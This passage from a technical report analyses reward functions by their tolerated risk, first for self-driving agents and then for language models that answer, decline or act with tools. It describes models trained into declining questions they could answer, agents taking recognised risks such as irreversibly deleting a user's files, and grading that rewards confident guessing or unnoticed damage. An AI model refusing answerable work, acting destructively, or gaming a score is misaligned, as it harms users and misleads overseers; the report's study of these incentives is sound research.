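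Still, research is getting closer to real vehicles. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning on recorded driving data and ran it on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, including in situations with other vehicles. If researchers reuse a reward function from a simulator in a project like that, they also carry over its risk tolerance.

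### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses self-play, in which one policy controls many cars at once and learns from their encounters. The calculations below are this report's own, and they assume that a parked car gets a return of 0 and that a crashing car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents on thousands of nine-second traffic scenes recorded on real roads. An agent gets 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. If a collision ended the trip, the indifference point would be p = 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43, and the reward function would accept a crash on 57% of trips.

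But in this set-up a collision doesn't end the trip, so the agent can take the penalty and still reach the goal. If the collision counts only once, a trip with one collision that still reaches the goal returns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is more than parking returns. The reward function therefore fails the ordering check for that trajectory. An agent that always arrives could average 1.33 collisions per trip before parking returned more.

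Discounting complicates this a little. Cornelisse and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the agent collides at step 45 and arrives at step 90, the discounted penalty is 0.48 and the discounted reward is 0.40, so parking scores slightly higher. If it collides at step 20 and arrives at step 40, crashing and arriving scores higher again. The ranking therefore depends on how far away the goal is, which a designer would be unlikely to choose on purpose.

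Papers differ on what happens after a collision, so that rule needs checking first. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides stops immediately and stays in the scene as an obstacle. It can no longer reach its goal, so for the test the trip is over. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) removes the car from the scene.

Distelzweig and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and deduct α + 0.1v for a collision, where α is a number the designer sets and v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s the penalty is α + 1. They trained one policy with a simple reward that uses α = 0.5, and another that can adopt several driving styles, including an "aggressive" one with α = 0.3 and a "normal" one with α = 3. The table leaves out the small terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Its distances are based on a 90 m trip, which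 takes nine seconds at 10 m/s.

| Reward function | Return for a crash | p | Highest tolerated crash rate | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues, if a collision ended the trip | −0.75 | 0.43 | 57% | 0.11 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple | −1.5 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.18 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, "aggressive" | −1.3 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.16 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, "normal" | −4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.41 |

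These rewards are better in one respect than most in the survey. Distelzweig and colleagues reward reaching the goal instead of distance or speed, so a car can't collect a large reward on its way to a crash, and all three settings rank crashing below parking. But their risk tolerance is hardly different. Even the "normal" driver would rather drive and crash on one trip in five than stay parked, and its 0.41 km per collision falls between Isele's figure and LeTS-Drive's. That figure would be higher on longer trips, but the trips would have to be about 440 km long to match the drunk teenager's.

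These papers show that recent, well-regarded methods still use collision penalties about the same size as the reward for a single trip. But a handful of papers can't show whether driving rewards in general have improved since the survey. That would take a new survey, with the same correspondence about missing details.

The trained agents drive much better than one might expect from these figures. Cornelisse and colleagues report that an average of 0.44% of the agents in each unfamiliar scene collided, far below the 57% in the table. An agent that can arrive without crashing earns more reward by doing so, even if far worse driving would still be acceptable under its reward function.

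### When the penalty is an input

Several newer systems train a single network to drive under many different reward functions. During training, they draw the reward weights at random for each car and give them to the policy as part of its input. Whoever runs the network later can choose among these rewards, so the systems don't have one fixed risk tolerance, as the survey treated each reward function as having.

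Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used this method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, aiming to eventually deploy a car in Tartu, Estonia. Their cars earn 0.25 for each waypoint on a route of up to eight. A collision with another vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) from the reward, where C is a random number between 0 and 1 and v is the speed in m/s. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 2C. A collision ends the trip only if C is at least 0.5.

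If we ignore the small rewards for comfort and lane-keeping, completing a route with all eight waypoints returns 2. At C = 1, crashing halfway returns 1 − 2 = −1, so p is 1/3 and the tolerated crash rate is 67%. At C = 0.5, crashing halfway returns 0, the same as parking, so p falls to 0. When C is below 0.5, the car keeps going after a collision and can still collect every waypoint, for a return of at least 1. Half of the cars in training therefore have a reward function that gives a trip with a collision a higher return than staying parked.

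The shortcut from the previous section works for the whole range. The waypoints are about five seconds apart, or 50 m at 10 m/s, so the car earns 5 per kilometre. Dividing the penalty of 2C by 5 gives 0.4C kilometres per collision. The test result therefore varies with C from 0 to 0.4 km, and no single value describes the system.

This variety is deliberate, because Sisask and colleagues want traffic to include careless drivers so that the policy learns to cope with them. A lax indifference point at C = 0.1 is therefore not a fault in itself. The indifference point that matters is the one at the setting used for actual driving. Sisask and colleagues set every penalty to its maximum for their evaluations, so C equals 1 and the implied tolerance is one collision per 0.4 km.

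The input does change how the cars behave. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a C below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. But behaviour doesn't closely follow the calculated tolerance. Distelzweig and colleagues lowered their "normal" driver's α from 3 to 0.3 and changed nothing else. The tolerated crash rate rose from 20% to 43%, while the rate of collisions that the car itself caused in difficult scenes with rule-based traffic rose from 3.7% to 4.9%.

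One likely reason is that a car seldom gains anything by crashing, so even a small penalty is enough to discourage it. Sisask and colleagues suggest the same reason for a similar pattern in their own results. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no further difference. The method's best-known result is also consistent with this explanation. Sisask and colleagues recount that Gigaflow, the earlier system that both teams followed, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

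In principle, an adjustable penalty would let a designer train first and choose a risk tolerance afterwards, but the range of penalties used in training limits that choice. To match even the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per collision, Sisask and colleagues would have to set C to about 5,000, and they trained their policy only on values up to 1.

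## The same test applied to language models that may decline to answer

A language model that is allowed to say "I don't know" has the same kind of choice as the self-driving car. Answering is the gamble, since the answer may be wrong, and declining is the safe default. If a grader assigns scores to correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", its indifference point is the chance of being right at which answering and declining have the same expected score.

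### What a wrong answer has to cost

Many tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or declining. The formula for p then gives (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining, and a guess with no chance scores the same. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, p is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

A designer can also start from the confidence that an answer should require, t, and solve for the penalty. If a wrong answer costs L, then p = L / (1 + L). Setting p equal to t gives

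L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If a model is 90% likely to be right, the expected score from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as from declining.

| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Highest tolerated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% |
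| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

In the second row, a blind guess among four options has the same expected score as declining. A grader can get the same thresholds without negative marks by giving t points for declining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because rescaling all three scores leaves p unchanged.

The threshold t applies to each question separately, so the overall error rate is usually well below 1 − t. For example, if a model is 95% sure of half its answers and 60% sure of the rest, it should answer every question when t = 0.5. It will be wrong 22.5% of the time, although the threshold allows a 50% chance of error on any single question.

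### The case against right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but developers choose models by their benchmark scores, and declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading.

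Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so WildBench may also favour making something up over saying "I don't know".

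OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but a penalty of about 0.04 per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that declined every question would score higher.

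Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target and the corresponding penalty in each question's instructions. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) Several human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. If the target is explicit, grading can be objective even when the number is somewhat arbitrary. They also want the main benchmarks changed, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

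A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It compared each model's ordinary answers with the results of a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, such as from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, where declining earns nothing, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead.) The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard, they didn't decline often enough to keep any of the four scores from falling below zero at penalties of 3 and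 9.

Some reported scores now penalise errors. The 2026 paper cites a "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This sets t at 0.5, which is better than zero but stays the same whatever the question is about.

### Training with three scores

Developers can use the same scores as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards. The first copy received 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including declining, which gives an indifference point of 0. The second received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which gives an indifference point of 0.5. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult, the first copy was wrong on 47.7% and almost never declined. The second was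 wrong on 18.8% and declined about 37%. Because it declined more often, the second copy also gave fewer correct answers, 44.4% against 52.2%.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty itself. In one experiment, they trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on medical exam questions. The table shows results on 4,183 questions kept out of training.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence required | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
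|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.9% | 0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% |

Accuracy among answered questions is above the required confidence in every row. That is necessary but not sufficient, because an average can hide individual answers below the threshold. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, which requires 90.9% confidence, the model declined 99.6% of the questions. No copy reached that accuracy even on the questions it chose to answer, so declining almost every question is roughly the best policy under this reward.

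On competition mathematics, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its rate of declining from almost nothing to 34%. The copy trained without a penalty got 75% of the declined questions right, which is below the 90.9% accuracy at which answering breaks even under a penalty of 10.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on logic puzzles, where a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer led the model to decline every puzzle. This time the reward wasn't the cause, because it favored a much better policy that training failed to find. With the penalty at 20, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 per puzzle, while a model that always declines gets 0. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1.

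Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model decline questions it could answer. If answering everything loses points on average, training pushes the model towards declining, and this effect can spread from questions it gets wrong to questions it could answer. As answers become rare, the training signals that could restore them weaken, including the penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the model appears to be improving. Within ten training steps, models in their tests stopped answering questions they could still solve.

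They also found that a popular training method, GRPO, can change the indifference point. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. This can change the indifference point because the spread differs between groups. In a group of eight where seven responses decline and one answers, a correct answer ends up with +2.65 and a wrong one with −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 100. When nearly all responses decline, the effective penalty is thus 1 and the indifference point is 0.5, whatever penalty the designer chose. Mohamadi and colleagues avoided this by using a variant without the division, and Wei and colleagues' penalty was already 1.

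Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding answers with confidence below t when the model is in use. An operator can then change t without retraining the model. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models scored higher than a confidence-reporting model on competition mathematics whenever errors were penalized. They suggest that small errors in reported confidence matter a lot near the threshold.

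Others propose adjusting the reward for declining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that tuning this reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, which is consistent with the formula for p. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward with how often the model gets a question right, arguing that a fixed threshold of 0.5 ignores difficulty. That may help training, but the model's chance of being right already reflects difficulty. If the reward also depends on difficulty, the tolerated risk changes between questions even when the stakes are the same.

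### Acting, asking or stopping

When a language model works as an agent, using software tools on someone's behalf, its mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent can delete some large files, ask whether the user needs them, or stop. If it deletes files the user needs, nobody can get them back.

Suppose the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and the training environment has no user to reply, so asking also earns 0. If deleting important files counts as a failure, it earns 0 too, so p is 0 and the agent loses nothing by trying, however likely the damage. If the grader checks only the free space, destroying the files earns 1, which is more than stopping earns. The ordering check then fails, as it did for the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked.

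The table first adds a penalty of 9 for damage, then a user who answers questions. A task completed after asking is worth 0.9 because interrupting the user carries a small penalty.

| Reward | Damage | Best safe option | Success | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only, damage counts as failure | 0 | 0 (stop) | 1 | 0 |
| Completion only, damage goes unnoticed | 1 | 0 (stop) | 1 | none |
| Penalty for damage, nobody to ask | −9 | 0 (stop) | 1 | 0.90 |
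| Penalty for damage, user replies | −9 | 0.9 (ask) | 1 | 0.99 |

When the model can ask for permission, the chance of damage that the reward function accepts falls from 10% to 1%, with the same penalty for damage. Asking usually gets the task done, so acting without permission saves only the reward lost by asking. This reason for caution disappears in an environment where nobody answers.

Completion-only grading is common. SWE-bench, an influential programming benchmark, checks whether an agent's code change passes a set of tests. According to the 2026 paper, the benchmark doesn't distinguish a wrong change from a response that admits uncertainty. As with the driving simulators, the danger is in reusing the scoring where mistakes do harm, such as for an agent with access to a company's live systems.

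*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that agents take risks they can recognise. Its 328 test cases were built from simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about it in general terms, and 60% to 88% of the time when shown the full record of what the agent did. When they had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

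Those last figures probably overstate how reckless agents are in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues selected situations in which an agent had already gone wrong. The models are also old, mostly from 2024. The results also don't show that completion rewards caused the behaviour. Tang and colleagues suggest it arose because safety training had mostly used conversations instead of tasks with tools. Adding safety instructions raised GPT-4o's rate of safe action from 9% to 54%, so a large part of the problem could be corrected without changing any reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an experiment like Mohamadi and colleagues', with copies of one agent trained under different penalties for damage.

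### The grader's tolerance and the model's own

Like the driving agents, a language model may not behave as its reward's indifference point suggests. Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward favors answering only when the model is more than 50% confident. Without documents to consult, the Llama model trained with this reward answered about a quarter of the questions in MuSiQue, the hardest of their four question sets. Only a third of those answers were right, so the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

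A model's tolerance for risk can also depend heavily on its instructions. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the prompt said that declining would score zero, it declined 1.5%, and its error rate rose from 21% to 77%. Mohamadi and colleagues found much less change when they told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, the models hardly ever declined at any penalty. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model may detect that it lacks an obscure fact more easily than it detects an error in its reasoning.

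Training one model to follow a stated penalty has had limited success too. Mohamadi and colleagues drew the penalty at random for each mathematics problem and put it in the prompt, much as the self-play driving systems do with their reward weights. The share of problems the model declined to answer changed by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty.

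In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure models' risk tolerance directly. They gave six models and 100 people three simulated tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning urgency to patients, and investing money. In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Using both measures distinguishes participants who misjudge a danger from those who recognize and accept it.

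For each participant, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating perceived danger to the expected decision. The area under the curve, from 1 to 5, measures risk attitude, and higher values mean more aggressive choices. The curve's slope measures how strongly decisions respond to danger. Sun and colleagues also repeated identical situations 30 times to check consistency. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice 99.7% of the time on average, and Grok 4 did so 80.3%.

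Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive across all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Because the sample was so small, this one exception left the drone ranking with only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the others. The slopes didn't keep a stable order. The models' attitudes also fell within a narrower range than people's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to training that averages over human feedback. But six models would tend to cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both came from the same distribution.

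The study gives some support to the idea that a model has its own risk attitude, but it doesn't measure an indifference point. A danger rating of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of harm, and the area under the curve averages over all levels of danger. To find a model's own p, researchers would have to give it gambles with known probabilities and outcomes, or questions sorted by how often it gets them right, and see where it starts to decline them.

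### Who sets the threshold

Several parties could choose t. A benchmark's author can state it in the instructions, and a developer can build it into the training reward. A hospital or school that deploys the model can apply its own cut-off if the model reports reliable confidence, and a user could ask for more or less caution. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, its co-author Santosh Vempala also describes a target that could change with the context. The deploying organisation often seems best placed to choose, because it knows who is asking and what happens after a wrong answer, while the developer rarely knows either.

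Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty for wrong answers of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which means a model should answer only when it is at least 50% or 99% confident, respectively. A player who guesses wrong in a quiz loses a few points and soon learns the right answer, but a patient who trusts a wrong answer about a drug dose may be injured before anyone notices the mistake.

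The right threshold also depends on how much harm declining does. If a wrong medical answer scores −99, a correct one 1 and declining 0, t is 0.99. That suits a patient who can ask a pharmacist instead. If no other help is available and declining leaves a serious illness untreated, declining might be scored −20, and t falls to 0.79. A single threshold therefore won't fit every question, even within medicine. Three outcomes are also a coarse description. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, so a misspelled drug name gets the same penalty as a fatal dose.

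## What an indifference point does not show

An indifference point depends on only three returns, so two reward functions can have the same indifference point and still encourage very different driving. An agent trained on either may take more or less risk than expected from the indifference point.

### Collisions differ in severity

Suppose arriving returns 10 and staying parked returns 0. Reward A gives −50 for any collision. Reward B gives −5 for a scrape and −455 for a serious crash. If one collision in ten is serious, the average collision under B returns 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−455) = −50, the same as under A. Both reward functions then have p = 50/60 = 0.833, but they give different values of p when we calculate it separately for scrapes and serious crashes.

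| Failed trip ends in | p under reward A | p under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| an average collision | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| a scrape | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| a serious crash | 0.833 | 0.978 |

Reward A accepts a serious crash on 17% of trips, and B on about 2%. This difference affects which policies do well in training. Suppose one policy scrapes the car on 10% of trips and never crashes seriously, while another never scrapes it but crashes seriously on 4% of trips. Under A, the scraping policy has an expected return of 4 and the crashing policy 7.6, so the crashing policy ranks higher because its crashes are less frequent than the other's scrapes. Under B, the expected returns are 8.5 and −8.6, and the crashing policy ranks below leaving the car parked.

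The average also depends on the share of collisions that are serious, which reflects roads and driving rather than the reward function. On a motorway where half of all collisions are serious, the average collision under B returns −230, and p rises to 0.958 even though the reward function is the same.

The best remedy is to test lotteries that cover several severities, including some that trade one severity against another. For example, a car might have to choose between certainly scraping a barrier and swerving, which either avoids the collision or causes a serious crash. Under B, the swerve is justified only if its probability of success is above (−5 + 455) / (10 + 455) = 0.968. Under A, a scrape is as bad as a serious crash, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of success justifies the swerve. Returns have an arbitrary zero and unit, so a reward function over k outcomes has k − 2 independent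 indifference points, and the four outcomes here need two lotteries.

Knox and colleagues suggest dividing a collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and the cost of repairing the car. They propose this to avoid counting repairs twice, but it would also let a designer calculate p for each kind of harm. They mention miles per fatality as a measure that leaves less doubt about severity, though it still covers only distance driven and one kind of event.

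Successes also vary in how complete they are. If a reward function pays for progress as a share of the route, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average reward, 0.5 per trip, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The reward function's indifference point between a certain halfway drop-off and a gamble on arriving or never leaving is therefore 0.5. Knox and colleagues prefer the taxi that sometimes cancels, so their indifference point is below 0.5. The usual three trajectories can't reveal this fault because none of them drops a passenger off partway.

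### How bad a crash is, and how much people dislike gambling

Someone who won't set off without a 99.9% chance of arriving may think a crash is 999 times as bad as arriving is good. Or they may think a crash is less bad than that, but dislike taking chances. Their indifference point is the same in both cases.

Dyer and Sarin separate the two explanations with an example about oranges (*Relative Risk Aversion*, 1981). A person considers three oranges for certain as good as an even chance of eight or none. The lottery averages four oranges, so by the standard definition this person is risk-averse. But going from no oranges to three may matter to them as much as going from three to eight. In that case, three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, and so is the lottery. The person cares less about each additional orange but doesn't mind the gamble itself, which Dyer and Sarin call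 being relatively risk-neutral.

Other people could make the same choice for different reasons. If someone values every orange equally, four oranges are halfway in value between the gamble's outcomes, and accepting three shows that they dislike the gamble itself. If two oranges are already halfway for someone, insisting on three shows that they like risk, because they want more than the gamble's outcomes are worth to them. The standard definition still counts this last person as risk-averse, because three is less than the gamble's average of four.

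The standard measure of risk aversion, which Arrow and Pratt introduced in the 1960s, also combines the two influences. It applies to outcomes on a numerical scale, such as money or time. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* gives it for a utility function u as

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. A straight line has A = 0, and a curve that flattens as x increases has a positive A. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) also notes that several definitions of risk aversion coincide under expected utility but differ in other theories.

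Suppose a delivery robot loses t² points for arriving t minutes late. A certain delay of ten minutes costs 100. A gamble between arriving on time and arriving 20 minutes late costs 0 or 400, so it breaks even when the chance of being on time is 0.75. If the robot lost one point per minute instead, the break-even chance would be 0.5. To find the curvature, let x be the number of minutes early, so that ten minutes late is x = −10 and u(x) = −x². At that point u′ is 20 and u″ is −2, so A is 0.1 per minute. For a small gamble that wins or loses h, the two measures are related by

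p ≈ 1/2 + h × A(x) / 4

With h = 10, this gives 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.75, which matches the direct calculation. A designer can therefore check a reward for time, cost or energy use by calculating its curvature at many points, instead of choosing a few gambles. This measure doesn't work for crashing, parking and arriving, because they aren't points on a common numerical scale.

The basic comparison is still valid despite the mixture of motives. Dyer and Sarin accept that the two influences don't need to be separated if the aim is only to rank lotteries. If a reward function has the same p as people for the same gamble, it matches their preferences about that gamble, whatever their reasons.

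A designer who builds a reward from ratings of how bad things are can get the accepted level of risk wrong. Suppose people rate a crash as 99 times as bad as arriving is good, and the designer sets the returns to −99, 0 and 1. The indifference point is then p = 0.99, but only people who are risk-neutral relative to their ratings would agree with it. Dyer and Sarin discuss a simple way to add a dislike of risk by converting each rating v to a utility of −e^(−kv), with a larger k for a stronger dislike. With k = 0.01, the same ratings give p = 0.994, and the tolerated crash rate falls from one trip in 100 to one in 171.

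When a decision involves several experts, they advise asking each expert only for strength of preference. The organisation then applies a single attitude to risk, taken from the group's consensus or from whoever is responsible for the decision. A driving project could do the same, with doctors rating injuries and engineers rating damage.

Strength of preference is hard to measure, however. Dyer and Sarin review three methods. Lottery questions work only if risk attitude plays no part in the answers, which is what is in doubt. Asking what people would pay brings in their feelings about money. Asking them to compare differences directly relies on introspection, and no observed choice can confirm the answers. A designer who separates strength of preference from risk attitude therefore gets a better explanation of p, but has weaker evidence for it.

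### What expected return cannot express

Each additional percentage point of crash risk lowers expected return by the same amount, however high the risk already is. This differs from a hard cap on risk, such as a delivery company's refusal to accept crashes on more than 1% of trips, whatever the cargo. Returns of 10 for a completed trip and −990 for a crash give that limit for an ordinary trip. But if completing an urgent trip is worth 100, the same crash penalty raises the limit to 100/1,090 of trips, or 9.2%.

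A cap can also reverse a company's choice in a way that maximizing an expected return cannot reproduce. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 per trip and crashes on 1.5% of trips, while a slow policy earns 6 and crashes on 0.5%. Only the slow policy meets the cap, so the company must choose it. Then suppose bad weather cancels half of scheduled trips. Per scheduled trip, the fast policy now earns 5 and crashes 0.75% of the time, while the slow policy earns 3 and crashes 0.25% of the time. Both meet the cap, so the company switches to the fast policy. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing both options with the same third outcome has changed the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues construct an abstract example of the same reversal.

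Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward function of the usual kind, which depends only on the current step, ranks policies as a cap does, except in trivial cases such as when every policy already meets the cap. A reward function can still make one chosen policy the best if that policy involves no chance or memory. But training seldom finds the best policy in a complex task, so Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

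Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for general caution. A designer might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking square roots of the returns would produce that preference, because √5 is 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. But they show that if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, the returns of one must equal the returns of the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Such a change does not alter p, so no reward function can have returns equal to the square roots of another's in every environment.

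One reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which an ordinary reward function doesn't record. In a single known environment, a designer can sometimes fix this by adding that history to the state. The delivery robot's squared penalty works because its state can include a clock. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same approach for their example of an agent that wants to reduce variance.

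Some of the gaps are unrelated to risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some sets of acceptable policies cannot be singled out by any such reward function. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and may keep left at both or right at both, but must not switch. Any reward for the separate steps that makes both consistent policies optimal also makes switching optimal. Here too, recording the robot's earlier choice in the state would solve the problem. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or show that none exists.

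Expected return also leaves out any preference for giving extra weight to the worst cases. A common measure that does give them extra weight is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The table compares two policies over 100 trips, using reward B's returns of 10 for arriving, −5 for a scrape and −455 for a serious crash.

| | Rare serious crashes | Frequent scrapes |
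|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 99 | 69 |
| Scrapes | 0 | 31 |
| Serious crashes | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of trips | −83 | −5 |

The expected returns are identical. CVaR is the average return of only the worst five trips. With rare serious crashes, those trips are one crash and four arrivals, so CVaR is (−455 + 40) / 5 = −83. With frequent scrapes, all five are scrapes.

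CVaR also changes the indifference point. When a gamble has one good and one bad outcome, an agent that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% tolerates one twentieth of the failure rate that an agent maximising expected return does. For a serious crash under reward B, the tolerated rate falls from 2.15% to 0.11%. But once 5% of trips end in a serious crash, the worst 5% are all crashes, so CVaR stays at −455 even if the crash rate rises to 50%.

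Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, changes the weights on probabilities instead. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains that the theory allows two people with the same utilities and probabilities to value a gamble differently. In the simplest case, a function r converts the probability p of the better outcome into a decision weight. If r(p) = p², a gamble that returns either 10 or −50 is worth the same as a certain return of 0 when p² = 0.833, so p is 0.913.

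A designer who needs a cap or extra weight on bad outcomes should state it and test for it separately, alongside p. Several training methods can pursue such objectives, but expected return has no universal replacement. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues) compared 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do and found none that could express everything the others could and was also straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

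Their comparison distinguishes objectives that transform each trajectory's return before averaging, as with the square roots above, from objectives that take averages first and then combine them, as a cap on the crash rate does. Transforming each return first keeps the result linear in probability, so a designer can calculate p from the transformed returns. The formula for p may not apply to objectives that average first.

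### The reward function's tolerance and the policy's

A trained policy can accept more or less risk than its reward function does, as the driving and language-model results showed. One cause is imperfect learning. A car that crashes constantly early in training may learn to stay parked, much as some language models learned to decline questions they could answer.

An agent may also take more risk than its reward function accepts because it misjudges probabilities. Under reward B, a car should stay parked if the chance of a serious crash is above 2.15%. If the true chance is 5% but the agent has learned to expect 1%, it sets off, for an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 455 = −13.25. A stricter penalty might hide the error, but it wouldn't correct the agent's estimate. Finally, the training algorithm may maximise something other than expected return. An agent that maximises CVaR with reward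 B accepts only about a twentieth of the crash risk at B's indifference point.

Experiments on language models help separate these causes, although the experimenters stated the scores in the prompt and did not train the models on them. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions and told them the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered the same scores as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

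The models, which date from 2024, could evidently weigh up a gamble, but often failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their own confidence. Wu and colleagues then gave them the three tasks in separate prompts. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 they would have scored by refusing every question. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the separate prompts slightly lowered the average score.

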